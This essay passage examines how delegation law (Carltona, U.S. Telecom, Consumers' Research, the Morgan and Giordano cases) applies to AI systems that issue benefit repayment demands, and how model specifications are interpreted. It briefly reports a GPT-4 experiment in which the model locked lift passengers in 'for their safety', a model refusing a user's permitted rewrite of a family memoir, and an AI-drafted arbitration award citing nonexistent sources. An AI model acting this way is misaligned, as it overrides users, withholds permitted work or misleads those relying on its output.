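Developers also write general principles for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method of training models to follow such principles. A model criticised its own answers against a principle drawn at random, then revised them. A model also judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and the developer used those judgments for further training. Someone or something has to interpret the principle each time, and no appeal court corrects a bad reading. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the annotators and algorithms that rank answers have considerable discretion when principles conflict.

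He and colleagues illustrate the problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. They told the language model GPT-4 to follow these laws while operating a lift during a virus outbreak. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model locked them in for their own safety. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good, so the laws could support either decision.

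### Contradictions and divergent readings

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested principles that a developer actually uses by looking for contradictions in the text of the Model Spec. They split it into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal rank, since the document already settles conflicts between ranks. A language model then searched each group for situations where two rules applied and no answer could satisfy both. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five of them by hand.

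In one of the five contradictions, a user asks the model to add comments to code and return only the code, which happens to contain a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, but under another, code meant for use should normally run. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began internal discussions. Five contradictions among 405 rules is not a bad record for a rulebook, though we don't know how many the search missed.

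Instructions that don't contradict each other can still leave many choices undecided. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, such as one for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. They gave the requests to twelve models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so this doesn't tell us how often models diverge in ordinary use.

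They then had three AI judges compare the answers of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues blame the Spec's wording, because if five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. Xie and colleagues are more cautious, because models also differ in training and ability, and outsiders don't know which version of the Spec OpenAI used for which model. Hard requests may also produce more bad answers.

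The judges' disagreements with each other are better evidence about the text, because all three had the full Spec and judged the same 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of them, OpenAI's o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model refused. Two other models judged the refusal. Gemini accepted it because the Spec lets a model push back politely against requests that harm the user's own interests, while Claude objected because the Spec lets users transform text that they supply. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the judges' disagreements came from interpretation rather than oversight, so many would probably remain even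 if newer models made fewer careless mistakes.

### Borrowing from statutory interpretation

Courts have dealt with disputes over what a rule means for centuries, partly through canons, which are conventions for reading legal texts. He et al. tested canons on AI judges. They took 56 principles from an early version of Claude's constitution and asked five models whether the answers in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a principle about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

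Those numbers probably overstate the problem. A single dissenter among five was enough to count as disagreement. The original principles were also written for choosing the better of two answers, and the researchers turned them into commands that every answer must obey. It is easier to judge which of two replies better supports "a sense of brotherhood" than whether a reply about spreadsheets supports it at all.

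The researchers then told the judges how to interpret the five principles that caused the most disagreement, for example narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. They tried 12 such approaches on 5,000 conversations. The judges generally disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instructions on interpretation, although some approaches helped only with particular principles.

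Rewording had a larger effect. In this experiment, one model judged each answer 12 times, using a different approach each time, and the researchers measured disagreement among the judgments from 0 (none) to 1 (an even split). Disagreement fell from 0.337 to 0.016 when they changed the command "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity".

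Another command changed from "discourage and oppose" torture to "not promote or condone" it, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial shift in meaning in the revisions the researchers selected. But an answer that never mentions torture satisfies the new wording and arguably not the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings may not match what the rule's author intended. For example, an instruction to bill every claimant would produce perfect agreement even if its author meant to bill only some of them.

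### What an outsider could check

The standards in *Yakus* were definite enough for outsiders to tell whether the administrator had followed them. Many rules that agencies already have would fail a comparable test for AI systems. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) collected 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and found that an AI assistant could obey or break fewer than half of them in a single answer or action. The share was 68% for the developers' own specifications but 25% for rules on financial conduct, because regulation tends to place duties on firms. The manager therefore can't just paste the benefits regulations into a prompt, because someone has to turn the agency's duties into instructions about individual letters.

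Rhodes and Singer also tested models against the rules that did qualify. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's document. The documents differ in difficulty, so these figures don't rank the companies. Changing the AI judge left the ranking of models the same but moved one model's overall score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. For someone facing a demand for $1,900, what matters is whether the system obeys its rules well enough, but these results let an outsider judge that with less confidence than which of two systems obeys better.

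Guidance she could use would refer to facts that both she and the agency can establish. One example is "Send no demand if repayment would leave the household with less than its monthly rent." Both could check those amounts, just as a court can compare what the FCC collects with what its programmes cost. "Treat claimants fairly" gives them no such facts to check. The agency head would also have to say what counts as income and which month to use, and could add worked examples for households with irregular pay. Like the pilots' rule, this instruction will sometimes give a silly result, so the agency would need a way to make exceptions and record the reasons.

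Checking whether the system applied the weight of 4 requires a different kind of check. One unfair letter doesn't show that the system failed to follow its instructions, because the formula allows some. An auditor would need a large sample of cases, including people who received no demand, and someone independent of the manager to decide which demands were fair. The agency would also have to keep the version of the system and the instructions that were in use when it sent the letters, or the auditor might test a different system.

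None of this helps if the guidance is secret. In France, a 2016 law treats public algorithms as administrative documents, so people can ask for the rules that define them. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), notes that the law's obligations apply even when an algorithm only helps an official decide. If the claimant could read the rent instruction, she could use her lease, bank statement and the letter to show that the system had not followed it.

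## May a delegate hand the decision to someone else?

The claimant may accept that the rent instruction is clear but still object to who applied it. Congress gave the power to recover overpayments to the agency, not to a program that one of its managers switched on. Under the common-law maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate. Someone who chooses an agent has agreed to rely on that agent's judgment, not a stranger's.

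In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the nondelegation doctrine is a version of this maxim. The people delegated legislative power to Congress, so Congress can't subdelegate it. But if every delegate had to obey the maxim strictly, the head of a benefits agency would have to read every file. Courts avoid this by treating the maxim as a presumption about what the legislature wanted.

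### Officials inside the department

In 1942 the British government requisitioned a factory from Carltona Ltd, a food manufacturer, under wartime regulations. An assistant secretary in the Ministry of Works made the decision and signed the letter. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter.

Lord Greene rejected the objection in the Court of Appeal in 1943. He reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. On this view the minister hasn't delegated anything, so the maxim doesn't apply. Lord Greene relied on Parliament to prevent abuse, because the minister must answer there for what officials do and for giving an important decision to someone too junior to make it competently.

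The *Carltona* principle does not cover some powers that a minister must use in person. It also depends on the relationship between a minister and civil servants, which many public bodies lack. In 1953 the Court of Appeal held that the London Dock Labour Board could not let its port manager suspend dockers for misconduct, because nothing in the dock scheme allowed the board to delegate its disciplinary power. Ministers also needed legislation to delegate to contractors, and the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets them authorize outside bodies to carry out many of their functions. Under the Act, what those bodies do generally counts as the minister's own act.

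American courts reach a similar result for officials. When a statute gives a power to a federal officer or agency, courts presume that a subordinate may exercise it unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise. For example, if a statute gives a decision to "the Attorney General", she can normally leave it to her deputy. The D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, stated this rule in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC*.

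Agency heads have good reasons to use this freedom. They have little time, and their staff usually know the subject better. Giving a decision to career staff may also reassure the public that it won't change with the next political appointee. In *Submerged Independent Agencies* (2023), Brian Feinstein and Jennifer Nou describe how political appointees hand power to civil servants with job protection, which gives parts of ordinary departments some of the independence that Congress usually reserves for special commissions. Such delegation can go far even within government, as when the power to approve new medicines passed from a cabinet secretary to career officials.

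### Outsiders

*U.S. Telecom* concerned a power that the FCC did hand to someone outside the agency. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local phone service. New companies could not afford to build whole networks, so Congress told the FCC to decide which parts of the existing networks the established companies had to share. The FCC had to consider whether a new company's service would be "impaired" without access to a given part.

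Courts rejected the FCC's first two attempts, the second partly because the agency had ignored differences between local markets. For the switches that route calls, the FCC thought it lacked the information to judge each market, so it provisionally declared that new companies were impaired everywhere and let state regulators find otherwise for particular markets.

The FCC did give the states criteria. For instance, a state had to end the sharing of switches in any market with at least three competitors besides the established company. But the states could define each market almost as they liked, and the number of competitors depended on how they defined it. A company that disliked the result could ask the FCC for a ruling, though the FCC did not promise to reply.

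Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the court, held the arrangement unlawful because an agency may not subdelegate its decisions to an outside body, private or governmental, without affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The FCC argued that the Act did not forbid the arrangement, but Williams refused to treat silence as permission. He reasoned that responsibility clearly stays with the agency when a subordinate decides, but that people may not know whom to hold responsible when an outsider does, and that the outsider may have aims of its own.

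Agencies may still get three kinds of help from outsiders. They can make an outsider's consent a condition of their own approval, as when the federal superintendent of the Fire Island seashore required drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. They can have outsiders collect facts, as when a contractor surveyed residential treatment centres and the agency then decided which to certify. They can also take advice, provided they make the final decision themselves. Williams warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision and call it advice, and that a vague claim to have the last word is not enough.

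Matthew Stephenson, who was Williams's clerk that term, examines the ruling in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2021). He notes that Williams ignored expertise in the opinion, though it usually matters a great deal in administrative law. The FCC's main defence was that state regulators knew local markets better than it did. Williams neither disputed this nor gave it any weight. Stephenson reads Williams as accepting some less accurate decisions to keep the agency responsible for them. If so, an agency can't justify letting an outside AI system decide who must repay merely by showing that the system makes fewer mistakes than the agency's staff.

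Stephenson also suggests how the FCC might have saved its plan. The states could have sent reports and recommendations, and the FCC could have issued the decisions itself. Even if the FCC had accepted nearly all of the recommendations, each decision would have been its own, and companies could have challenged it as such. The results might have been almost the same as under the plan the court struck down.

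Some earlier cases don't fit the rule well. A federal board certified pension actuaries who had passed a private society's exam, which the board had neither designed nor directly reviewed. The D.C. Circuit still found in 1977 that the board superintended the process "in every respect". That year the Supreme Court let states decide whether some fathers who had lost their jobs, for example in a labour dispute, counted as unemployed for a federal benefit.

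Stephenson thinks the wording of the statutes might explain these cases. The Telecommunications Act required the FCC itself to consider impairment, whereas the benefits statute referred to unemployment "determined in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary". On that reading, an agency has more room to use outsiders, and perhaps software, when Congress asks it to set standards rather than make decisions. But Stephenson points out that if so much depends on small differences in wording, the rule gives agencies less guidance than it seems to. He also asks how a court is supposed to recognise a rubber stamp.

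### Private bodies and the Constitution

Even with permission from Congress, an agency can't give government power to a private body without supervising that body. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine, and it rests on two coal cases. The first, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules might have interests opposed to those of the smaller companies that had to obey them.

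Congress tried again with a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The proposals bound nobody until the commission adopted them. The Court upheld this part of the scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them.

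The phone charge in *Consumers' Research* raised the same issue, because the FCC relies on a private non-profit company to run the Universal Service Fund. The challengers claimed that this company really set the charge. Justice Kagan replied that the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. If a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC what it means. Anyone who objects to one of the company's actions can have the FCC review it afresh.

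The company must submit its estimate of what the subsidies will cost under the FCC's rules at least 60 days before each quarter, and the carriers' total expected revenue at least 30 days before. The FCC can revise these figures before it publishes the rate, and then has 14 days to change its mind before the rate is "deemed approved". The challengers argued that this phrase let the company's figures become law if the FCC did nothing. Kagan answered that the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the rate by the time the 14 days began.

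The challengers also called the FCC's approval a rubber stamp because the agency rarely changed the company's figures. Kagan held that a private party may make recommendations if they cannot take effect without the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given". She doubted that the approval rate reveals much. Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before submitting them, so the agency may raise its objections then. The company's task is also narrow, so there may be little to dispute.

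These are good reasons not to infer carelessness from a low rejection rate, but Kagan's test doesn't depend on them. If consent counts no matter how readily an agency grants it, the agency could apparently satisfy the test while giving the decision hardly any attention.

This is hard to reconcile with Williams's warning about rubber stamps, but Williams asked whether Congress had let the agency hand its decision to someone else, while Kagan asked whether the Constitution prohibited the arrangement. An agency might therefore satisfy Kagan's test and still lose under the statute. Courts might also distinguish a delegate that adds up revenue under detailed rules from one that makes difficult judgments, because Kagan emphasised how little policy the company could make.

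Her test would still rule out some arrangements. For example, food companies may decide for themselves that an ingredient is generally recognised as safe. Logan and Lenehan, food and drug lawyers discussing the ruling in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al.*, find this hard to reconcile with the private nondelegation doctrine. The companies are making a substantive decision under federal law, and it is unclear whether the Food and Drug Administration keeps real authority over it.

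### Can two lawful delegations add up to an unlawful one?

The federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had ruled against the FCC on a different theory. It thought the Constitution might allow Congress to give the FCC broad power, and might also allow the FCC to rely on a private company, but not both together. It worried that the double delegation left voters unable to hold anyone responsible.

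The judges borrowed this reasoning from a 2010 case about the President's power to dismiss officials. The President could remove certain senior officials only for good cause, and those officials could remove the members of an accounting board only for good cause. The Supreme Court assumed each restriction was acceptable alone but held that together they left the President too little control over the board.

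Kagan accepted that logic for dismissals, because both restrictions weakened the same power. She rejected it for the phone charge, because two separate rules applied. One bars Congress from letting an agency legislate, and the other bars an agency from letting private people govern. An arrangement that comes close to breaking both rules still complies with both. In *Sunshine Anthracite*, the Court had likewise rejected a complaint about vague guidance and a complaint about private power without considering their combined effect.

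Her answer convincingly explains the two doctrines, but it doesn't remove the Fifth Circuit's practical worry. A vague instruction makes it harder to tell whether a decision is wrong, and a private delegate makes it harder to tell who made it. Someone who faces both problems has more trouble than someone who faces only one.

The 2010 case may also be the better comparison for some chains of software. Suppose the manager can stop the main AI agent only after a day's notice, and the agent can recall a sub-agent's letters only before they reach the post room. Each limit might be tolerable alone, but together they could leave the manager unable to stop any letter in time, because both restrict the same power to countermand (to stop or change what a delegate decides).

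### Approval before a decision takes effect, or review afterwards

Courts disagree about how much of that power an agency must have over a private body. In 2020 Congress created a national system of rules on doping and safety in thoroughbred racing. A private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes the rules and helps enforce them, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

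At first the FTC had little control over the rules, and the Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022 for giving a private body "the last word". Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, as the Sixth Circuit recounts in its ruling on the Act. After this amendment, the appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all accepted how the rules were made, though the Fifth Circuit still objected to how they were enforced.

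According to a petition from the State of Oklahoma, which opposes the law, the Supreme Court vacated all three courts' decisions and told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again in December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit again held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional in June 2026.

The Fifth Circuit objected that the Authority can investigate people, search for evidence, impose fines and ask a court for an injunction "without the FTC's say-so". The Congressional Research Service explains that a penalty takes effect as soon as the Authority imposes it, unless an administrative law judge or the FTC suspends it during an appeal. The FTC can reverse the penalty later, but the Fifth Circuit thought this too late to make the Authority subordinate to it. The Fifth Circuit also noted that people under investigation may settle to avoid further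 trouble, in which case the FTC might never review the charge.

The Sixth Circuit thought review by the judge, and possibly by the FTC, was enough oversight. It added that the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to seek permission before any enforcement action. The challengers had attacked the Act on its face, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. They had not shown this if the FTC could fix the problem with a rule. The Sixth Circuit therefore relied on a power the FTC had not used, while the Fifth Circuit focused on what the Authority could already do without permission.

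The FTC does review the Authority's decisions. TrueNicks, a thoroughbred breeding publication, reported in *Fifth Circuit Again Strikes Down HISA Enforcement Power* that the commissioners held a hearing on 1 May 2026 about a fine and suspension that the Authority had imposed on the trainer Phil Serpe. Their decision was due by the end of June. Even if the FTC later cancels a suspension, the trainer has still missed the races held while it was in force.

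Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the split, and the federal government wants it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The petitions were still pending in mid-September 2026, when the Supreme Court Report, a website that estimates each petition's chance of being heard, put the government's at 62%, compared with about 4% for a typical paid petition.

The choice between approval beforehand and review afterwards matters a great deal when a system sends thousands of demands. Suppose it sends 10,000, 1,000 of them wrong, and one in ten of the people wrongly billed appeals. Review afterwards covers only the 100 mistakes that are appealed, and the agency keeps the money from the other 900 people. Approval beforehand covers all 10,000 demands, but a caseworker who approves them in batches of 400 could finish in 25 clicks without reading any of them.

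Approval beforehand therefore protects people better than an appeal only if the approver examines each case. An appeal makes someone examine a particular case, but it doesn't help people who pay without protest. An agency could combine the two by holding back any demand to which the system assigns low confidence and automatically suspending collection whenever someone appeals. That would address some of the Fifth Circuit's concerns, since a claimant who appealed would not have to pay first and wait for a refund.

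### Is there a private nondelegation doctrine at all?

Some lawyers think courts have combined several different objections into one doctrine against delegating to private bodies. A brief on the Reason Foundation's website, filed in *Consumers' Research*, argues that "There is no such doctrine." On this view, Article I limits how much power Congress may give away, whoever receives it, so a court should apply the same test to a private company as to an agency. Cases that seem stricter with private bodies would then either rest on other rules or have been misread.

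Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, makes this case in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023). He would separate two questions: how much power Congress gave away, and whether a private decision-maker treats people fairly. The second question belongs to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's liberty or property.

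*Carter Coal* supports this reading to some extent. The Court objected mainly that coal companies could set terms for their competitors, and it found a violation of due process. It might have objected less to a disinterested private body. Logan and Lenehan report that Justice Jackson also doubted in *Consumers' Research* that the private doctrine has a constitutional basis. But Kagan's majority and both appeals courts in the racing cases treated the doctrine as a separate rule, so a lawyer advising an agency can't ignore it.

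Volokh's distinction is still useful, because supervision and self-interest need different safeguards. If a contractor keeps 15% of whatever its software recovers, it profits from unfair demands. The agency could reduce that problem by paying a fixed fee, without supervising the contractor more closely. But a contractor with nothing to gain can still misread the statute if nobody checks its work.

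### Where an AI system fits

The tests give different answers depending on whether the overpayment system counts as a subordinate, an outsider or a tool.

If a program counts as a subordinate, the agency can let it decide without special permission from Congress, and no caseworker has to approve each demand. Williams's reason for trusting subordinates would apply fairly well to a system the agency built and runs itself, since the agency could hardly blame anyone else. But the D.C. Circuit's presumption covers subordinate officers and agencies, and a program is neither. *Carltona* also fits poorly, because Lord Greene expected ministers to choose officials of suitable seniority. A program has no rank or career from which to judge its competence, so the agency would need test results instead.

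The system looks more like an outsider if a company runs it on its own servers and can change how it behaves. Under *U.S. Telecom*, the agency would then need permission from Congress to let the system decide who must repay. Otherwise, the system could collect facts or recommend demands, but an official would have to make the decision. Even with permission, the agency would need to supervise the company closely enough to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine. If the letters went out automatically and the agency reviewed only appeals, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would count against it. The caseworker's batches would probably pass Kagan's test, because no demand takes effect until a public official approves it, but they could still run afoul of Williams's rule against rubber stamps.

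Ownership alone shouldn't settle this. A company whose monthly update changes which households receive demands has considerable power over claimants, even if its contract calls it a supplier. If the company had sold the agency the program and had no further involvement, it would have no more power over claimants than the maker of a calculator.

If the system is only a tool, the agency hasn't subdelegated anything, because the manager decides and the program carries out the decision. A program that subtracts monthly rent from monthly income and applies the agency head's rule to the result is a tool in this sense. Calling the program a tool is a mistake if it also decides whether an adult daughter's wages count as household income, a question the agency head left open. The FCC made a similar mistake when it described the states as fact-finders but let them define the market.

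The company that runs the Universal Service Fund must ask the FCC about unclear rules. The manager could keep an AI agent closer to a tool in a similar way, by requiring it to stop and refer the file whenever the rule doesn't settle a question, such as whose wages to count. An official would answer, and the agent would apply that answer to later cases. This works only if the agent detects that the rule is unclear. If it simply counts the daughter's wages, no official will see the question, so someone would also have to check a sample of the cases it didn't refer.

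Agencies have an incentive to call almost any system a tool, because they then need nobody's permission to use it. But if the program was only a tool, the manager made the decision to demand $1,900 from the claimant, and the agency can't excuse a bad demand by blaming the software.

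## When must a named official decide in person?

If the program is only a tool, a person made the decision, but perhaps not the person the statute named. The benefits statute, for example, could have said that "the Director shall determine" whether recovery is fair. Courts usually let staff act for a named official, as under the *Carltona* principle. Sometimes they require the official to decide in person, and must then settle how much of the work the official has to do and how anyone could prove that the official did it.

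### The Morgan cases

The leading American cases began with a dispute about commissions on livestock sales. The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 let the Secretary of Agriculture cap the commissions charged by market agencies, which bought and sold animals for customers, but only after a "full hearing". In June 1933 the Secretary lowered the commissions at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agencies brought fifty suits. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from private conversations with his staff.

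A lower court struck out these allegations, but the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated them in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary's order included the words "careful consideration of the entire record". Chief Justice Hughes refused to treat them as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the statute by mere assertion.

The Court held that the order would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary had not. Later courts quote its rule as "the one who decides must hear". Hearing could include reading. An examiner could take the testimony, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the official who made the decision had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified it.

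The Court left open whether the Secretary could have given the whole case to an assistant. If he could, the assistant would have had to make the order as well as conduct the hearing. The rule therefore forbids splitting a decision so that one person weighs the evidence and another signs, but it may allow delegating the whole decision. An agency splits the decision this way if its AI agent assesses the files and the Director merely signs the demands.

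Before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Secretary testified about how he had made his decision. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics, all collected before he took office. He looked through parts of it now and then to get the general idea. He read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and he discussed the case with officials in the Bureau of Animal Industry. They had drafted 180 findings, which he accepted after changing a few rates. He described the order as "my own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

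The Court assumed that he understood the evidence well enough. It also agreed with the government that judges should not probe the mental processes of an official who gave the hearing the law required. It struck the order down anyway, because he had not given that hearing. The Bureau had in effect prosecuted the agencies and then written the findings, which the agencies didn't see until the order arrived.

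When the government asked for a rehearing, the Court refused and described the same testimony more harshly, stressing that the Secretary had not based the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence, as the 1936 rule required. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's earlier assumption that he had understood the evidence well enough.

The first explanation is more useful to an agency, because it describes something the agency can do. The benefits agency could send each claimant the AI agent's proposed findings and let her answer them before anyone decides. She would know whether the agency had done this, regardless of what the Director was thinking.

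The agencies' lawyers had also argued that when evidence supports two conclusions, a subordinate's summary must fairly present both, because a subordinate who picks one has taken over part of the decision. The Court did not adopt this as a rule, but it is a sensible test for a summary that an AI system writes. The Director can decide the question that the statute assigned to her if the summary gives the rent, the wages and the doubt about whose wages count, but she has nothing left to decide if it gives only the conclusion that household income is sufficient.

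### What the last ruling did to the first

The litigation continued because the district court was holding over half a million dollars that the agencies had charged above the 1933 rates. To decide who should get the money, the Secretary set rates for 1933 to 1937 at the same level as before. The agencies accused him of bias because he had criticised the 1938 ruling in a letter to a newspaper. The district court let them question him about how he had reached his conclusions, including how much he had studied the record and consulted his staff.

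The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941) held that this questioning of the Secretary was improper, because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. The ruling left the 1936 rule in place but removed the most direct way to enforce it. The challengers had won the right to prove that the Secretary had not considered the evidence, and they learned what he had done largely from his own testimony. Since 1941, challengers normally can't ask those questions. An official who signs without reading still breaks the rule, but a court may never find out unless there is evidence of it in the papers or somebody volunteers it.

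There are good reasons for the restriction. If every losing party could cross-examine the Secretary, he would have less time to read the next record, and his staff might advise him less frankly. But it also protects officials who decide carelessly.

Software could supply some of the missing evidence. A case management system can record which files the Director opened and for how long. If she approved 400 demands in one minute, it would be clear that she didn't read them, without anyone asking about her mental processes. A court might still refuse to give the claimant that record, since the 1941 ruling also covered questions about how the Secretary had studied the evidence. The ruling would not stop the agency's own auditor from seeing it.

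Occasionally, the text of a decision shows that AI wrote it. *He Who Decides Must Hear* (Schumacher 2026) describes a Quebec case in which the Superior Court quashed a private arbitration award because AI had generated significant portions of it. The arbitrator's reasons cited scholarly articles and court decisions that do not exist. The court left open the possibility that an award could survive if the arbitrator had used AI only minimally or on a less important issue. If the AI had cited real sources, its use would have been much harder to detect, even if the arbitrator had done no more of the thinking.

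### Predicting what the official would decide

Congress can also require a particular official's judgment where there is no hearing. Under a 1968 law on wiretaps, federal investigators needed a judge's order to listen to a suspect's calls. Before a prosecutor could apply for one, the Attorney General or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated had to authorize the application.

In October 1970 a prosecutor in Maryland wanted to tap the phone of a suspected drug dealer named Giordano. The Attorney General, John Mitchell, was away from Washington and had authorized his Executive Assistant, Sol Lindenbaum, to act for him in his absence. Lindenbaum reviewed the request, concluded from Mitchell's past decisions that he would approve it, and had Mitchell's initials placed on the memorandum. A judge then granted the order.

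In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), Justice White held that the government could not use the wiretap evidence. The government relied on a general statute that lets the Attorney General delegate his functions to anyone in the Justice Department. White accepted this as the ordinary rule but concluded that Congress had made an exception for wiretaps by specifying who could approve them.

The law's history supported him. A 1961 bill would have let the Attorney General designate any officer of the department, and the department itself had asked Congress to narrow the choice. Professor Blakey, who drafted the basic outline of the 1968 law, told a House committee that there might not always be time to reach the Attorney General. He said investigators would have to let those cases go, and called that "the price we will have to pay". A Senate report explained that if abuses occurred, the lines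 of responsibility would lead to an identifiable person.

Congress wanted a senior official to be able to refuse a wiretap that investigators wanted and a judge would probably have allowed, so White's reasoning did not depend on whether Lindenbaum had correctly predicted the official's decision. A prediction based on past approvals may miss a case in which the official would have changed his mind.

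The same objection applies to a program trained on the Director's old decisions, even if it agrees with her in 97 cases out of 100. It would be a useful adviser, and perhaps a more consistent one than her deputy. But if the statute requires her judgment and she never sees the files, she hasn't exercised that judgment in any of the 100 cases, including the 97 in which she would have agreed with the program.

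### The right official under the wrong name

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Chavez*, which concerned two more wiretaps. Lindenbaum had approved the one on James Fernandez's phone while Mitchell was unavailable, applying Mitchell's standards as he understood them. The Court excluded the evidence from that wiretap too. An official who must personally approve each application therefore can't satisfy the law by setting standards and leaving an assistant to apply them.

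Mitchell had personally approved the other wiretap, on Umberto Chavez's phone. But the papers submitted to the judge named Will Wilson, an Assistant Attorney General, as the approving official. They included a letter signed in Wilson's name stating that he had reviewed the request and found probable cause, though he had not examined the file. His deputies had standing permission to sign his name whenever the Attorney General's office approved a request, and the department considered this a "ministerial act", meaning one that involves no judgment.

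Five Justices let the government use this evidence. White, writing for them, acknowledged that both the application and the judge's order should have identified the person who authorized the application. But he regarded this as a reporting requirement, meant to help show that a proper official had approved the application, as Mitchell had. He also doubted that the judge would have been more hesitant if the papers had named Mitchell instead of his subordinate.

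In both cases the Court was more concerned with the decision than with the signature. The Giordano wiretap was invalid because nobody with the necessary authority had approved it, even though Wilson's name was on the letter. The Chavez wiretap was valid because someone with that authority had approved it, even though the letter falsely named Wilson. By the same reasoning, neither a printed signature at the foot of a benefits demand nor its absence proves much about whether the Director decided anything.

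Justice Douglas, writing for the four dissenters on this point, argued that the law was meant to assign responsibility when the application was made. Mitchell first acknowledged his role about a year later, in an affidavit opposing the motion to exclude the evidence. By then the wiretap had produced evidence against an alleged drug trafficker, so Mitchell had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility. If the wiretap had proved embarrassing, he could have kept quiet, and anyone tracing responsibility through the papers would have reached Wilson.

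Douglas makes the better argument about accountability, even if White was right not to exclude the evidence. An official who must put her name to a decision before she knows how it will turn out has more reason to be careful than one who can wait for the result before claiming it. The benefits agency could easily avoid the problem by recording the name of whoever approves each demand at the time of approval, and printing it on the letter.

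The Justice Department's mistakes were also routine. The Solicitor General told the Court that papers naming the wrong official affected 99 cases and 807 defendants. Mitchell's failure to authorize applications properly affected another 60 cases and 626 defendants. By the spring of 1972 the department had revised its forms to show who had actually approved each application, which suggests complying had never been difficult.

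The Court required approval by the right person but did not examine, in either opinion, how carefully Mitchell had read the Chavez request. An Attorney General who initialled every request unread might therefore have passed the same test.

Mitchell at least had a manageable number to read. Federal wiretaps under the law rose from 34 in 1969 to 238 in 1971, about one per working day. If the Director had to decide on 10,000 demands and spent five minutes on each, that would take about 833 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks. A legislature that wants one person's judgment on every case has to limit the number of cases, as Blakey was willing to do. Otherwise it should probably let her share the power with enough people to read every case.

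### A detention order that the minister had not considered

In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered a law that displaced the *Carltona* principle. The law, made in 1972, allowed detention without trial in Northern Ireland, starting with an interim custody order against anyone whom the Secretary of State suspected of involvement in terrorism. In July 1973 a Minister of State, who ranks below the Secretary of State, signed an order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape and was convicted for it.

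Many years later, the government released old files under its 30-year rule. Adams learned from them that there had been doubts at the time about whether his detention was lawful, as Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) recounts. He appealed, and the Supreme Court unanimously quashed his convictions because the Secretary of State had not personally authorized the detention. The case summary *Adams, Regina v (Northern Ireland)* (2020) reports that the Court found the law's wording unmistakably clear. The law separated the Secretary of State's role from other people's, and the Secretary of State personally had to consider whether the person was a suspect.

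This result is strict because a minister signed the order, and Parliament could have questioned him directly. The case for letting him act was therefore at least as strong as it was for the assistant secretary in *Carltona*. But the order let the government imprison someone without a trial, and a legislature has good reason to reserve such a power for one senior person.

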